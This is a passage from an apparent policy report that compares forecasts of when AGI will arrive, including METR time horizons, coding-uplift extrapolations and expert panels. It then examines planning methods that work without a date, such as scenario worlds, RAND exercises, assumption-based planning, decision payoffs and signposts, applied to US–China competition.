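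The Forecasting Research Institute runs a panel of AI experts and "superforecasters", people with an excellent record of predicting geopolitical events. In its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), panellists forecast when most of the panel would agree that AGI exists. To count as AGI, a system has to be on sale and cost no more than five times as much as human labour. It also has to outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90 percent of that occupation's useful non-physical tasks.

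Anyone can submit a probability distribution to the forecasting website Metaculus, which displays a combined median. Its main AGI question is *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020). To qualify, a single system must, among other criteria, reliably pass a two-hour Turing test in which judges try to expose it using text, images and audio. The prediction market Manifold has a copy of the question with the same definition. A separate Metaculus question covers "weakly general" AI.

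The research group AI Impacts surveyed more than 1,000 AI researchers in December 2024. Todd (2026) reports one of the survey's results, on mathematics, in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*.

| Forecaster | Date of forecast | Event | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project | November 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher | Likely in 2027 |
| AI Futures Project | November 2026 | Top-Expert-Dominating AI | 35 to 65% before 2028 |
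| Forecasting Research Institute, experts | April–May 2026 | Most of the panel agrees AGI exists | 80% before 2100; if so, median 2050, middle half 2039 to 2065 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters | April–May 2026 | The same | 80% before 2100; if so, median 2047 |
| Metaculus | July 2026 | Weakly general AI | Median August 2028 |
| Metaculus | July 2026 | First general AI system | Median October 2032 |
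| AI Impacts, AI researchers | December 2024 | AI solves an unsolved problem in mathematics, such as a Millennium Prize problem | Median about 2054 |

### Definitions and real disagreement

Some of these forecasts are compatible. A company could have a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 even if Metaculus' judges can still tell every AI system from a human in 2031. Replacing human AI researchers is a narrower achievement than passing as human under hostile questioning, and may come first.

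The gap between the AI Futures Project's forecast and the Forecasting Research Institute's is larger than it looks, because the median of 2050 given by the Institute's experts applies only if AGI arrives before 2100. They think that has an 80 percent chance. Without that condition, they give AGI roughly a 20 percent chance of arriving by 2039 and a 40 percent chance by 2050. The probability would pass 50 percent in about 2057.

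A stricter definition doesn't explain their later dates. The AI Futures Project requires AI to beat top experts, which is harder than beating someone at the 90th percentile. The institute does add conditions on price, commercial release and the panel's agreement, which might delay its date by some years. The AI Futures Project also assumes no slowdown. But a forecaster who accepts a 50 percent chance of Top-Expert-Dominating AI before 2028 if nobody intervenes, and gives it only 20 percent by 2039 overall, must see at least a 60 percent chance of a slowdown that starts almost at once and lasts more than a decade. Few people on either side seem to hold that view, so most of the gap is a real disagreement, largely about how soon AI will speed up AI research and by how much.

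The panel answered before METR published its findings about Anthropic, and some members have probably changed their views since. Their views had changed little before then. The institute asked the same people in mid-2025 and spring 2026 to rate how much AI would affect society by 2040, on a ten-point scale. The experts' average rose by 0.20 points and the superforecasters' by 0.39.

That scale may be more informative to an assessor than the AGI date. On average, the experts gave a 35 percent chance that AI's impact by 2040 would at least match agriculture's, and another 35 percent chance that it would be comparable to electricity's. Many of them evidently think AI could transform society before it meets the institute's definition of AGI.

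*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), an earlier analysis of the panel, attributed about half of the variation in forecasts to disagreement between experts and about half to each expert's own uncertainty. Choosing the right expert would therefore still leave an assessor with a wide range of possible outcomes.

### Extrapolating the length of tasks

The best-known way to forecast AGI from data uses METR's "time horizon". METR times skilled people on mostly software tasks, has AI models attempt the same tasks, and fits a curve of how a model's success rate falls as tasks get longer. A model's 50 percent time horizon is the length of task, measured in human working time, that it would complete in half of its attempts. GPT-4 had a horizon of about 3.5 minutes in March 2023, and METR estimated a horizon of at least 16 hours for an early version of Claude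 Mythos Preview in spring 2026.

If the horizon starts at h₀ and doubles every D months, then after t months it is

h(t) = h₀ × 2^(t/D)

Analysts disagree about the doubling time, D. In *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026), METR estimated it at about 196 days since 2019 but 89 days since 2024. The UK AI Security Institute's May 2026 estimate of 4.2 months falls between the two, though it is for the horizon at 80 percent success. A forecaster also has to decide how long a horizon an AI needs before it can replace people. The table starts from a horizon of 16 hours in March 2026 and counts a year of work as 2,000 hours.

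| Doubling time | Horizon of one working year | Horizon of three working years |
|---|---|---|
| 89 days | Late 2027 | Spring 2028 |
| 4.2 months | Summer 2028 | Early 2029 |
| 196 days | Late 2029 | Autumn 2030 |

The dates span three years, although every row uses the same formula and starting point. The AI Futures Project changed both assumptions in April 2026, cutting the doubling time from 5.5 months to between 4 and 4.5, and its estimate of the horizon an AI needs from three years to one. In the group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), its leader, Daniel Kokotajlo, moved his median forecast for an "Automated Coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028. An Automated Coder is an AI that a company would rather keep than its human software engineers.

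By August the group had concluded that the method had "huge weaknesses". *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) explains that nobody knows which horizon corresponds to an Automated Coder, or whether any finite one does. People also disagree about whether the doublings will get faster, and this can change the forecast date enormously.

METR's tasks have also become too easy for the strongest models. To find the task length at which a model succeeds half the time, METR needs tasks that the model often fails. When a model solves nearly everything, that length is beyond most of the tasks, and a few results can change the estimate a lot. In May 2026 METR called measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks. Harder tasks are slow to add, since timing a person on a month-long task takes a month. The 80 percent horizon is shorter, at 3 hours and 6 minutes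 for Mythos Preview, so it postpones the problem, but it will reach the same limit if progress continues.

A longer test suite would still measure only one kind of work. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* estimates that horizons are about 20 times as long on software tasks that are easy and cheap to check as on METR's suite, up from an earlier expectation of four times. It also suggests that horizons on randomly chosen tasks inside AI companies are two or three times shorter than on METR's suite. By these estimates, a model with a 16-hour horizon on METR's tasks would have a horizon of about 320 hours on the easily checked tasks and five to eight hours on ordinary company work. If horizons double every four months, that difference equals nearly two years of progress.

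Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that the difference is widening. Using data that OpenAI released about its own work, he finds that the 80 percent horizon on that work grew far more slowly from June to October 2026 than an extrapolation of METR's trend implies. The Redwood researcher had not seen the difference growing rapidly. Naam's evidence is newer and concerns the work that forecasters care about. But if staff give harder tasks to better models, the measured horizon will grow more slowly than the models improve. Naam also uses little data from Anthropic, where METR found the acceleration, because Anthropic hasn't published comparable figures.

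### Extrapolating how much AI helps programmers

The AI Futures Project now prefers to extrapolate "coding uplift", the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers at AI companies. An uplift of 1 means no help, so the group assumes that uplift minus 1 grows exponentially. If uplift is U₀ today, U\* when an Automated Coder exists, and the excess over 1 doubles every D months, the wait is

t = D × log₂((U\* − 1)/(U₀ − 1))

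In August, Kokotajlo's middle estimates were an uplift of 2 at the time, an uplift of 20 for an Automated Coder, and a doubling time of five months. These imply that an Automated Coder would arrive about 21 months later, in May 2028. Anthropic's staff reported uplifts with a geometric mean of 4 in an April survey, and the group derived a doubling time of about 3.5 months from the company's surveys. With those inputs, an Automated Coder arrives in early 2027. A METR study found an uplift of between 1.04 and 1.2, although METR thought this was too low because people who expected AI to help were less likely to take part. If the true figure in August was 1.04, Kokotajlo's other numbers imply arrival in spring 2030. The forecast therefore varies by about three years depending on which estimates of current uplift and doubling time the forecaster uses.

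The group also extrapolated the revenue of the leading AI company, which had grown tenfold for every 15 points on Epoch's Capabilities Index. All three methods gave similar dates, which made the group "somewhat more confident". Their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because the same few people chose the inputs for each method. The AI Futures Project acknowledged that its members might have leaned unconsciously towards their existing views, and that Eli Lifland saw the results of the simplified uplift model before setting his own inputs. The group also said that, apart from the model's inputs, the biggest reason Lifland's and Kokotajlo's forecasts for an Automated Coder differ is a "pure vibes-level difference".

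Three months later, METR found that Anthropic's progress had almost doubled in speed. This surprised the group, which took it to mean AI alone had sped up progress by a factor of 1.7. Even Kokotajlo, its most aggressive forecaster, had been using a model that gave less than a 4 percent chance of so large an effect by November. Zvi's *Quickly, There's No Time* quotes Lifland as saying his median for a Superhuman AI Researcher had moved from about 2030 to 2027.

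Lifland and colleagues checked the new date with several methods. Extrapolating improvements in AI's "research taste", its ability to choose promising experiments, gives July or September 2027. Extrapolating the uplift that staff report gives mid-2028. When the group kept only the runs of its model that matched the 1.7 estimate, the median was February 2027. The group now suspects that the model needs changing but has not decided how.

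Much of this revision depends on one assessment of one company. METR would not be surprised if the true acceleration were anywhere from 1.3-fold to 3-fold, and it reports that much of the evidence Anthropic redacted has several plausible interpretations. Zvi, a blogger who expects rapid progress, puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50 percent. He points out that small changes in how fast an exponential accelerates can greatly change a forecast date.

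### The record so far

No forecast of AGI's arrival has yet been proved right, so forecasters can only be judged on smaller questions. On those, they have mostly predicted slower progress than occurred. Before Mythos Preview appeared on METR's chart, the Forecasting Research Institute's experts expected the longest 80 percent horizon at the end of 2026 to be 3.4 hours. Mythos Preview almost reached that in May, before the survey had closed. The experts also didn't expect an eight-hour horizon until 2030, which implied that progress was about to slow sharply. Eight hours is fewer than one and a half doublings from Mythos Preview's result, which would take about nine months even at METR's slowest rate.

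Todd, who wrote an influential case for AGI by 2030 and sits on the institute's panel, scored his own forecasts and other people's in October 2026. In 2025 he had expected AI to score 32 percent on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics, by the end of 2026. It reached 40 percent by the end of 2025 and 94 percent by September 2026. He had also forecast a score of 23 percent on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, by the end of 2026, but AI reached 53 percent by the end of 2025. Most of the panel had forecast even lower scores on both tests. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have combined annualised revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, but the companies passed $100 billion in July.

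Forecasts may have been furthest off in mathematics. Researchers surveyed by AI Impacts expected AI to solve a problem as hard as the Millennium Prize problems in about 2054. AI seems to have solved one of the prize problems in September 2026, though mathematicians have not yet confirmed the proof. Todd had given this a 7 percent chance of happening by the end of 2027. He attributes his low forecasts partly to guessing halfway between the slow trend before 2024 and the faster one since. Most forecasters were right, however, that AI would not yet have large effects on GDP or employment.

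Reviews like Todd's somewhat overstate how much forecasters underestimate AI progress. If AI exceeds a December 2026 forecast in March, a reviewer can count the error immediately, but a forecast that was too high can't be counted as wrong until December. This bias is unlikely to explain errors as large as the one on FrontierMath. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* also acknowledges that its median expert seems to be substantially underestimating progress.

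Metaculus' forecasters moved their predicted dates for AGI later, which doesn't fit the idea that AGI forecasts are also too late. The sequence of forecasts begins in December 2024 with the Metaculus question *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised*.

| Date of forecast | Median for weakly general AI | Median for first general AI system |
|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | December 2026 | |
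| February 2025 | | April 2030 |
| July–August 2025 | May 2027 | July 2032 |
| October 2025 | | June 2033 |
| March–April 2026 | April 2028 | September 2032 |
| July 2026 | August 2028 | October 2032 |

In the 19 months from December 2024 to July 2026, the median for weakly general AI moved 20 months later, so it was about two years away at both dates. This does not necessarily mean the forecasts were bad, because if an event has the same chance of happening every month, its median date stays the same distance away until it happens. A forecaster who believed this in December 2024, with a median of two years, would have given a 58 percent chance that weakly general AI would not arrive in the next 19 months. The other median is stronger evidence that forecasters changed their minds, because it went from about five years away in February 2025 to more than six years away in July 2026.

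AI thus beat forecasters' expectations on tests while their forecasts for general AI moved later. Forecasters may have learned that tests measure less of general intelligence than they had thought, or the membership of the crowd may have changed. Because membership can change, *A visualization of changing AGI timelines* (2026) follows individuals. During 2025 Kokotajlo and Lifland both moved their dates later, and in 2026 both moved them earlier, which does not fit the claim made at the Capitol that forecasts have consistently shortened.

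The AI Futures Project has also graded *AI 2027*, its scenario from 2025. In August 2026 it judged that events were moving at 70 to 90 percent of the scenario's speed, depending on which measures it counted. Revenue was ahead of the scenario, in which the largest AI company earned $38 billion a year in September 2026, while Anthropic was earning around $65 billion. But the group thought AI was speeding up software research much less than the scenario had implied. By November, after METR's findings, it estimated that AI's effect on the pace of research was five months ahead of the scenario. The group graded its own work, but it published a spreadsheet of its estimates and admitted clear misses.

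One of the AI Futures Project's misses concerns the competition with China. Its estimate of how far the American advantage in compute would shrink depends on Beijing starting to merge the country's AI projects in 2026, and the group now thinks it would probably have heard if the merger had begun. But its forecast that Chinese models would be about six months behind was roughly right.

### What a wide range is worth

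None of these methods gives an assessor a reliable date. A single report moved Lifland's median by about three years, and the forecasts of the Forecasting Research Institute's experts differ from his by decades.

Forecasts vary widely on whether AGI will arrive before 2030, when the American advantage in compute becomes harder to predict. The institute's experts give about a 20 percent chance of arrival by 2039, so their figure for 2030 must be lower. Metaculus' quartiles in October 2025 implied between 25 and 50 percent. The AI Futures Project's forecasters give 35 to 65 percent before 2028, if nobody slows AI down. These forecasts contradict any plan that treats early arrival as certain, but an assessor who dismisses it would have to explain why both Metaculus and the AI Futures Project are badly wrong. An assessor who refuses to forecast has no grounds for treating arrival in 2028 differently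 from arrival in 2090.

Forecasters may all be wrong in the same direction, because they study the same few benchmarks and companies. That is a good reason to widen the range of plausible dates, but the measured trends still make some dates less likely than others. For example, a time horizon of 16 hours or more is hard to reconcile with the view that AI will need decades to do a day's programming.

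Averaging the forecasts would discard some of their information. If one group gives 10 percent and another 60, the average is 35 percent, a figure that neither group's reasoning supports. An assessor learns more by recording what each forecast depends on. The early forecasts assume that AI's effect on research will keep growing and that performance on short, checkable tasks is a fair guide to performance on other tasks. The late ones assume that progress will slow or that the remaining obstacles are much harder than the tests suggest.

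If forecasters can tell that they will move their dates closer next year, they should move them now. Zvi similarly complains that people should have made most of the November revisions months earlier. The 2026 revisions show which evidence changed forecasters' minds, but an assessor needs a separate reason to expect the next revision to go the same way.

How useful the range is also depends on the decision. An official cannot use it to judge whether to expect AGI in 2027 or 2029. It is much more useful for planning a thirty-year weapons programme that starts now, because even the Forecasting Research Institute's experts put the chance of AGI before the programme ends at roughly one half.

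## Can strategy be made without a date?

An official who trusts no forecast of AGI can still assess the competition under each of several futures and choose policies that do well in most of them. This extends the check of writing a diagnosis for each plausible date, because the official also compares policies. Several American groups have recently tried versions of this approach.

### Eight possible worlds

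Jake Sullivan was President Biden's national security adviser, and Tal Feldman is a law student who has built AI systems for the American government. In *Geopolitics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Foreign Affairs, January 2026), they argue that confident advice about AI always rests on a hidden assumption about the future. People who want to spend heavily on the most advanced models assume that breakthroughs will build on each other and be hard to copy. People who want to spread American systems abroad often assume the opposite.

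Sullivan and Feldman ask three questions to make these assumptions explicit. Will AI progress accelerate towards superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human abilities and can improve itself, or will it level off for a long time? Will rivals find it easy or hard to catch up after a breakthrough? Is China racing to the frontier, or does it plan to imitate American advances later? Two possible answers to each question give eight possible worlds.

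| World | AI progress | Catching up | China | Main American task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Superintelligence | Hard | Racing | Reach the frontier first, perhaps with a new Manhattan Project, and work with China to avoid losing control |
| 2 | Superintelligence | Hard | Not racing | Protect the lead, leave time for safety work, and reassure other countries |
| 3 | Superintelligence | Easy | Racing | Strengthen cyber and biological defences while staying at the frontier |
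| 4 | Superintelligence | Easy | Not racing | Use a brief lead to build defences or to block others |
| 5 | Limited | Hard | Racing | Fund research and manufacturing steadily, and get AI into wide use |
| 6 | Limited | Hard | Not racing | Use a comfortable lead to improve medicine, education and industry |
| 7 | Limited | Easy | Racing | Spread American systems abroad faster than China spreads its own |
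| 8 | Limited | Easy | Not racing | Make American and allied systems the default, as in the contest over 5G |

Sullivan and Feldman think computing power, energy, advanced manufacturing, skilled people and allies are among the things worth having in most of these worlds. Few people in Washington oppose any of them. The disputed policies do well in some worlds and badly in others. In World One, Sullivan and Feldman would tighten export controls as far as the government can enforce them. In World Seven, where China could copy the technology anyway, they think controls would help less and might even hurt American efforts to sell AI abroad. This concession is more persuasive coming from Sullivan, who was in office when the United States imposed its main chip controls and has reason to defend them.

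None of the three questions is about the date, although the date can change which country is ahead within a single world. In Forethought's March 2026 essay *Broad Timelines*, the philosopher Toby Ord suggests that export controls may have backfired by 2035, since China will have had 13 years to build a chip industry in response. The three answers for World One are the same in 2028 and 2035, but the United States would have far more compute than China in 2028 and possibly not in 2035. One world can also turn into another. Sullivan and Feldman expect that if the United States reached superintelligence while China was holding back, China would start racing at once.

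To turn the worlds into a strategy, Sullivan and Feldman advise policymakers to choose a "base case", the world they consider most likely, and test each proposal against it. Policymakers should then hedge against the most dangerous worlds, while intelligence agencies watch for signs of change and update the odds. Sullivan and Feldman use probabilities openly and reject only the prediction of a single outcome.

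A base case can be the most likely world and still be unlikely. Suppose an official gives the likelier answer to each of three questions a 60 percent chance and treats the questions as independent. The most likely world then has a probability of 0.6³, or about 22 percent. Ord makes a similar point about dates. He calculates that Daniel Kokotajlo's forecast at the time gave transformative AI a 28 percent chance of arriving in the current presidential term, 35 percent in the next, 13 percent in the one after that, and 24 percent later. A government that prepared only for the next term, the most likely one, would ignore a 65 percent chance that transformative AI arrives at another time.

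Sullivan has been vague about his own odds. In The Cognitive Revolution's *Jake Sullivan on Navigating AI Uncertainty and Managing Competition with China*, a podcast interview from summer 2025, he called transformative AI within a couple of years a "distinct possibility" but said it was not certain even by 2030. That position is reasonable, but it fits both a 10 percent chance and a 70 percent chance, which could call for very different budgets.

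### Assuming that AGI is near

CNAS's *Superpowers and AGI* (2026) examines one future in more detail. The Washington think tank stipulates that AGI is imminent or already exists, and makes no judgment about whether or when that will happen. Its analysis is therefore a long conditional forecast. It describes five ways in which AGI could change the balance between the United States and China:

- faster economic growth
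- more influence over the information people receive
- new military capabilities
- loss of control over the AI itself
- political upheaval

CNAS concludes that a country with AGI would not automatically dominate its rival. The country would have to find valuable tasks that AGI could do more cheaply than the alternatives. CNAS also thinks China's attitude to AGI is mixed. AGI is becoming a higher priority for Beijing, but the Chinese AI community is not organised around it as Silicon Valley is, and may never be. If that is right, neither of Sullivan and Feldman's two answers about China fits well.

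CNAS uses four phases instead of dates. Both countries are pursuing AGI, then one is about to get it, then one has it and the other does not, and finally both have it. An official can prepare for each phase without knowing the year, but has to recognise when it begins. CNAS warns that the phases may blur together if the arrival of AGI is "neither discrete nor observable". An official also can't work out from the phases how to divide this year's money, because that depends on how long the present phase will last. CNAS sensibly advises the government to "balance near- and long-term AI bets", but following that advice requires deciding how much to put into each.

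RAND has instead put people into an imagined crisis and watched what they recommend. Its "Day After AGI" exercises resemble the war games that net assessors use, but each lasts only two hours. Rich Girven, who works on them, describes the goal as "not prediction but preparedness". By late 2025, his team had completed 52 runs using nine scenarios. RAND's *Center for the Geopolitics of AGI* now counts hundreds of simulations. In one scenario, which Shenk, Chessen and colleagues (2026) ran ten times with 119 participants, someone accidentally releases a virus designed with AI and causes a pandemic.

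In *Infinite Potential*, the scenario closest to the competition with China is "Two Moonshots", which Predd, Chessen and Smith (2025) ran six times. Participants play senior officials advising the president. They first learn from American intelligence that China has decided to spend $200 billion on a programme to achieve AGI within 12 months. Then a leading American company claims to have already reached AGI and asks for government support.

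The scenario supplied the dates, but participants still had to forecast. According to Predd and colleagues, their advice depended on how much time they thought was left to act and on whether they thought being first would bring a lasting advantage. Participants who expected a lasting advantage wanted an aggressive response, which would have meant bypassing the government's normal procedures. Participants also disagreed about whether falling behind China was worse than an accident with AGI. Those more worried about falling behind wanted to speed up American AI or counter China's, while those more worried about an accident were willing to give up some of the American advantage for an understanding with Beijing.

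The six discussions show that stipulating when AGI arrives doesn't settle the argument about takeoff speed. Six discussions are not enough to tell how common these views are among real officials.

### Finding the assumptions behind a plan

An older RAND method starts from the plan instead of a forecast. RAND developed it for the US Army, which was trying to write doctrine for wars up to 30 years away. The Army's planners had been extending current trends to describe the most likely future world. *Assumption-Based Planning* (Dewar, Builder and colleagues, 1993) argues that this was reasonable during the Cold War but not after the Soviet empire collapsed. Paul Bracken, who wrote the guide to net assessment, was one of its two reviewers.

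Planners who use the method first list a plan's assumptions, which are the claims about the future that must be true for the plan to work. An assumption is important if the plan would have to change significantly without it. The planners then look for plausible events that would make each important assumption fail. To stop people from merely projecting current news forward, Dewar's team asked 16 experts to imagine waking after 30 years of sleep. Each expert had to guess the Army's role in the new world after asking ten yes-or-no questions about it. Their questions, such as whether the United States was still acting as the world's policeman, showed which changes they thought possible.

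For each vulnerable assumption, the planners choose signposts, which are events or measurements that would show it is failing. They also look for shaping actions, which make the assumption more likely to hold, and hedging actions, which prepare the organisation in case it fails.

For example, suppose the United States plans to keep its lead by denying China chipmaking equipment. The restrictions would take about five years to reduce Chinese chip production, so the plan assumes that AGI will not arrive before then. A signpost might be AI companies starting to replace their researchers with AI. An agreement with China to slow development would be a shaping action, because it would make AGI less likely to arrive too soon. Preparing a faster crackdown on smuggled and rented chips would be a hedging action.

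Dewar and colleagues illustrate the method with a story about the oil company Shell, which they take from the strategist Peter Schwartz. Shell was considering a multibillion-dollar platform in a North Atlantic gas field, which would be profitable only if gas prices stayed high. European countries had informally agreed to limit Soviet oil and gas to 35 percent of their markets, and prices could collapse if better relations ended the limit. Shell's planners therefore listed people who might lead a Soviet opening to the West, among them Mikhail Gorbachev and the economist Abel Aganbegyan. In 1985 Gorbachev made Aganbegyan his chief economic adviser. Meanwhile, Shell had worked to cut the cost of the platform and had avoided paying high prices for oil fields and other companies. When oil prices fell, the company could buy reserves for half what they had cost six months earlier.

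Shell's hedges worked even though its planners had no date for the Soviet reforms. But a single success chosen by an admirer is weak evidence, and the remembered successes of Marshall's office are weak evidence for the same reason. Dewar and colleagues accept that no short-term result can prove a planning method right. They propose judging it by whether planners find it useful, which is a much easier test to pass.

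Assumption-based planning could still improve a net assessment. An assessor who calls an asymmetry "enduring" is making an assumption in Dewar and colleagues' sense, and could attach signposts to it. If the assessment relies on an American advantage in compute, the signposts could include the share of SMIC's chips that work and Huawei's output as a share of Nvidia's. Readers would know what to watch for, and the assessor would not have to predict when either share will rise.

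The method has more trouble with combinations of failures. If M assumptions might each fail, there are 2^M possible worlds, including the one where none fails. Three assumptions give eight worlds, the number that Sullivan and Feldman examine. Also asking whether AGI will arrive before or after 2030 would double that to 16. Dewar and colleagues report that business planners find more than six unwieldy, and they recommend studying each failure separately unless a combination clearly needs attention. In a competition over AGI, some combinations probably do, because a late date favours China only if China has learned to make good chips by then.

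### Why the budget brings probabilities back

Dewar and colleagues try to avoid predicting which future will occur, but they still need probabilities to shorten a list of assumptions. They rank each assumption by risk, which is its importance multiplied by its chance of failing, and drop the least risky. They admit that this can go badly wrong. For example, a planner might well have dropped the possibility that the Soviet threat in Europe would disappear.

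Dewar's team also found that a plan without a budget reveals very little about what the planners expect. The Army had ranked every modernisation project it might want if cost were no object. The team could identify almost none of the assumptions behind the list, because the projects covered nearly anything that could happen. After the Army cut the list to fit a budget, it reflected a much narrower view of the future. Lists of policies that are "worth doing in any future" have the same weakness. An official can approve all of them until the money runs out, and then has to decide which futures matter most.

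An invented example shows how such a decision depends on the date. Let p be the chance that AGI arrives before 2030. Policy E focuses on preparing for an early arrival, for example by stopping chip smuggling and protecting AI companies from theft. Policy L focuses on preparing for a late arrival, for example with equipment controls, power stations and engineering schools. Policy R does some of both.

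| Policy | Payoff if AGI arrives before 2030 | Payoff if it arrives later | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| E | 10 | 2 | 2 + 8p |
| L | 3 | 6 | 6 − 3p |
| R | 7 | 5 | 5 + 2p |

L has the highest average payoff when p is below 0.2, R when p is between 0.2 and 0.5, and E when p is above 0.5. An official who is confident that p is between 0.25 and 0.45 can therefore choose R without a more precise forecast. That estimate requires much less precision than a timeline, but it is still a forecast. An official who chooses R to get the highest average payoff is acting as if p were between 0.2 and 0.5.

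Some rules for choosing a policy use no probabilities. One is to pick the policy with the best worst case, which is R, because its payoff is never below 5. Another is to minimise the greatest regret, where regret is the difference between a policy's payoff and the payoff the best policy would have had. R's greatest regret is 3, against 4 for E and 7 for L, so R is also the choice under this rule. The example seems to show that the official can choose a policy without p.

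Whether the two rules agree depends on the payoffs. Suppose E's payoff if AGI arrives early is 20 instead of 10, because being first is extremely valuable. R is still best under the worst-case rule, but E is now best under the regret rule, because its greatest regret is 4 and R's is 13. R also no longer has the highest average payoff at any value of p, since L does better below about 0.19 and E does better above it. An official choosing between the two rules is in effect deciding how much the early case should count. In *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong*, an interview recorded in July 2026, Ord counts it as an error to minimise regret instead of maximising impact.

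The forecasters that an official might consult fall into different bands. The Forecasting Research Institute's experts put p below 0.2, Metaculus' 2025 figures were between 0.25 and 0.5, and some members of the AI Futures Project are probably above 0.5. With the original payoffs, this disagreement matters little. R is a good compromise because, for any p from 0.1 to 0.65, its average payoff is at most 0.9 below the best policy's. But if E's payoff in the early case is 20 and p is 0.65, R's average is 7.4 below the best policy's. So how much the disagreement about dates matters depends on how much an early AGI would change, and therefore largely on takeoff speed.

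People also disagree about the payoffs, so two officials who agree on p can still choose different policies. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum's copy of *Broad Timelines* argues that most people who work on AI risk should focus on early arrival. The commenter gives full automation of AI research a 50 percent chance within five years, and also thinks that work aimed at short timelines achieves more and remains useful if AGI comes late. In the example, raising E's late payoff from 2 to 4 would make E the best policy whenever p is above 0.25. *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage*, from the research group Forethought, describes a late case in which AI research is fully automated by the end of 2045 and China is about as likely as the United States to lead. A policy that pays off only if the United States leads would then be worth much less than it seems today.

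### When waiting is unsafe

An official who cannot settle on a value of p may prefer to wait for a signpost. To judge whether waiting is safe, Dewar and colleagues have the planner estimate how soon the assumption might fail, how much warning there will be, and how long the response takes to work. Waiting is safe if the warning time is longer than the response time. If there will be no warning, waiting is safe only if the organisation can respond quickly enough after the assumption fails. Otherwise it should consider acting now.

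By this test, an official could perhaps wait to restrict chip sales, because that affects Chinese models within a year or two. Restrictions on chipmaking equipment probably can't wait, because they take about five years to have an effect, and an official who holds off until AI starts automating its own research may get only months of warning. Power stations and engineering schools present the same problem. In his podcast interview, Sullivan preferred to develop rules and tools in advance and decide later when to use them. That could work for a regulation that Congress can pass quickly, but a country has to build a chip factory before it can hold one in reserve.

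Ord thinks it is a mistake to wait for the uncertainty to clear, since it probably won't clear until transformative AI is nearly here, when only crude emergency measures will remain. He wants governments to hedge more against early arrival by spending somewhat more on that case than its probability alone would justify. According to Wiblin, who interviewed him, Ord also wants them to build institutions and treaties that may take many years. Such long projects are less of a gamble than they seem. If AGI has a one-in-five chance of arriving before a five-year project is finished, and would make the project worthless, the project keeps four-fifths of its expected value.

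The example can include waiting. Suppose an official starts with L and switches to E when a signpost appears. This pays 6 if AGI is late. If AGI is early, it pays 8 when the signpost appears in time and 3 when it does not. With q as the chance that an early AGI gives enough warning, the average payoff is

6(1 − p) + p(3 + 5q)

When p is 0.3, waiting is better than R if q is above one third. When p is 0.5, q must be above 0.6, because the warning has to be more reliable when early AGI is more likely. An official who wanted to avoid forecasting AGI therefore has to forecast both AGI and the warning. The calculation ignores false alarms, which would make waiting less attractive.

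Acting early can also destroy options. Export controls encourage China to make its own chips, and lifting them later will not undo what it has learned. CNAS wants American officials to rehearse how and when they might block a Chinese AGI programme. If an American government intervened because of a false signpost, it might start a war over a programme that was going to fail. Dewar and colleagues add that a badly handled hedge can weaken the main plan. Their example is someone who tries to scare off a wild animal by standing firm, then backs away for safety and invites the attack.

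In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, RAND's Frelinger and Mueller (2026) look for a policy that avoids both dangers. They want the United States to make its AI industry harder to disrupt and to develop defences against AI-enabled weapons, much as stabilising nuclear forces made the Cold War less dangerous. They intend this to prevent disaster whatever course AGI takes and to keep long-term options open. Many of these defences would be useful in most of Sullivan and Feldman's worlds and do little to provoke China.

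Even if an official declines to name a date for AGI, the strategy still depends on an assumption about takeoff speed. Frelinger and Mueller worry about a race driven by the belief that the first country to reach AGI will gain an overwhelming and lasting advantage. Resilience is a very good investment if that belief is wrong, but if it is right, the second country's defences may fail within months, and the money might have done more good in the race.

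### Signposts that outsiders cannot see

A useful signpost has to be unambiguous and hard to fake. According to Dewar and colleagues, new weapons often provide good ones, because an army usually demonstrates a technology some years before it can deploy it, and the delay is fairly predictable. But they note that the anti-tank weapons in the 1973 Arab-Israeli war came as a surprise, and they conclude that the Army should hedge immediately against similar shocks. Political signposts are often harder to interpret. One United Nations peacekeeping mission does not show that the UN is replacing the United States as the world's policeman, and even several might not be enough to tell.

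AGI has both problems. Mitre and Predd, in *On the Geopolitics of AGI*, call its threshold unknown and "potentially unknowable", so people could disagree for years about whether AI has crossed it. The best evidence is also inside private companies. Jim Mitre of RAND pointed out in his 2025 testimony to a Senate subcommittee, *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems*, that the government is not developing this technology and has to make an effort to understand its current state. By contrast, the government could oversee the development of nuclear weapons because it ran the programme.

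In the Two Moonshots exercise, participants had to decide whether to believe a company that claimed to have AGI while asking for government support, which gave it a reason to exaggerate. In other circumstances a company may prefer secrecy, as Anthropic did with METR's evidence, and China may also hide a breakthrough. Measurements can also fail when officials need them. An official who had chosen a time horizon of one month as a signpost could not tell today whether AI had reached it, because METR's tasks don't give reliable results above 16 hours.

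CNAS recommends that the government track the inputs to AGI as well as the performance of the best models. Inputs such as chips, data centres and electricity are easier to see from outside and harder to fake. But compute can grow steadily while AI research suddenly speeds up, so inputs give early but vague warning. Performance tests are more specific but may warn too late. An official would need both. Dewar and colleagues advise deciding in advance who will monitor each signpost. For AI, that probably means outside evaluators with access to unreleased models, since intelligence agencies can't learn much from public releases.

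A signpost also has to be informative enough to change the decision. In the original example, an official who thinks p is 0.3 should choose R and switch to E only if p rises above 0.5. By Bayes' rule, the official multiplies the odds of early AGI, 3 to 7, by the ratio of the signpost's probability if AGI is coming early to its probability if it is not. A ratio of 2 raises p to 0.46, so the official should still choose R. A ratio of 3 raises p to 0.56, so the official should switch to E.

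Forecasters who start in different bands may still disagree after seeing the same signpost and agreeing on what it means. Someone who began with p at 0.1 would move to 0.25 after the more informative signpost, switching from L to R when the other official switched from R to E.

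## Can an assessment be finished before it is out of date?

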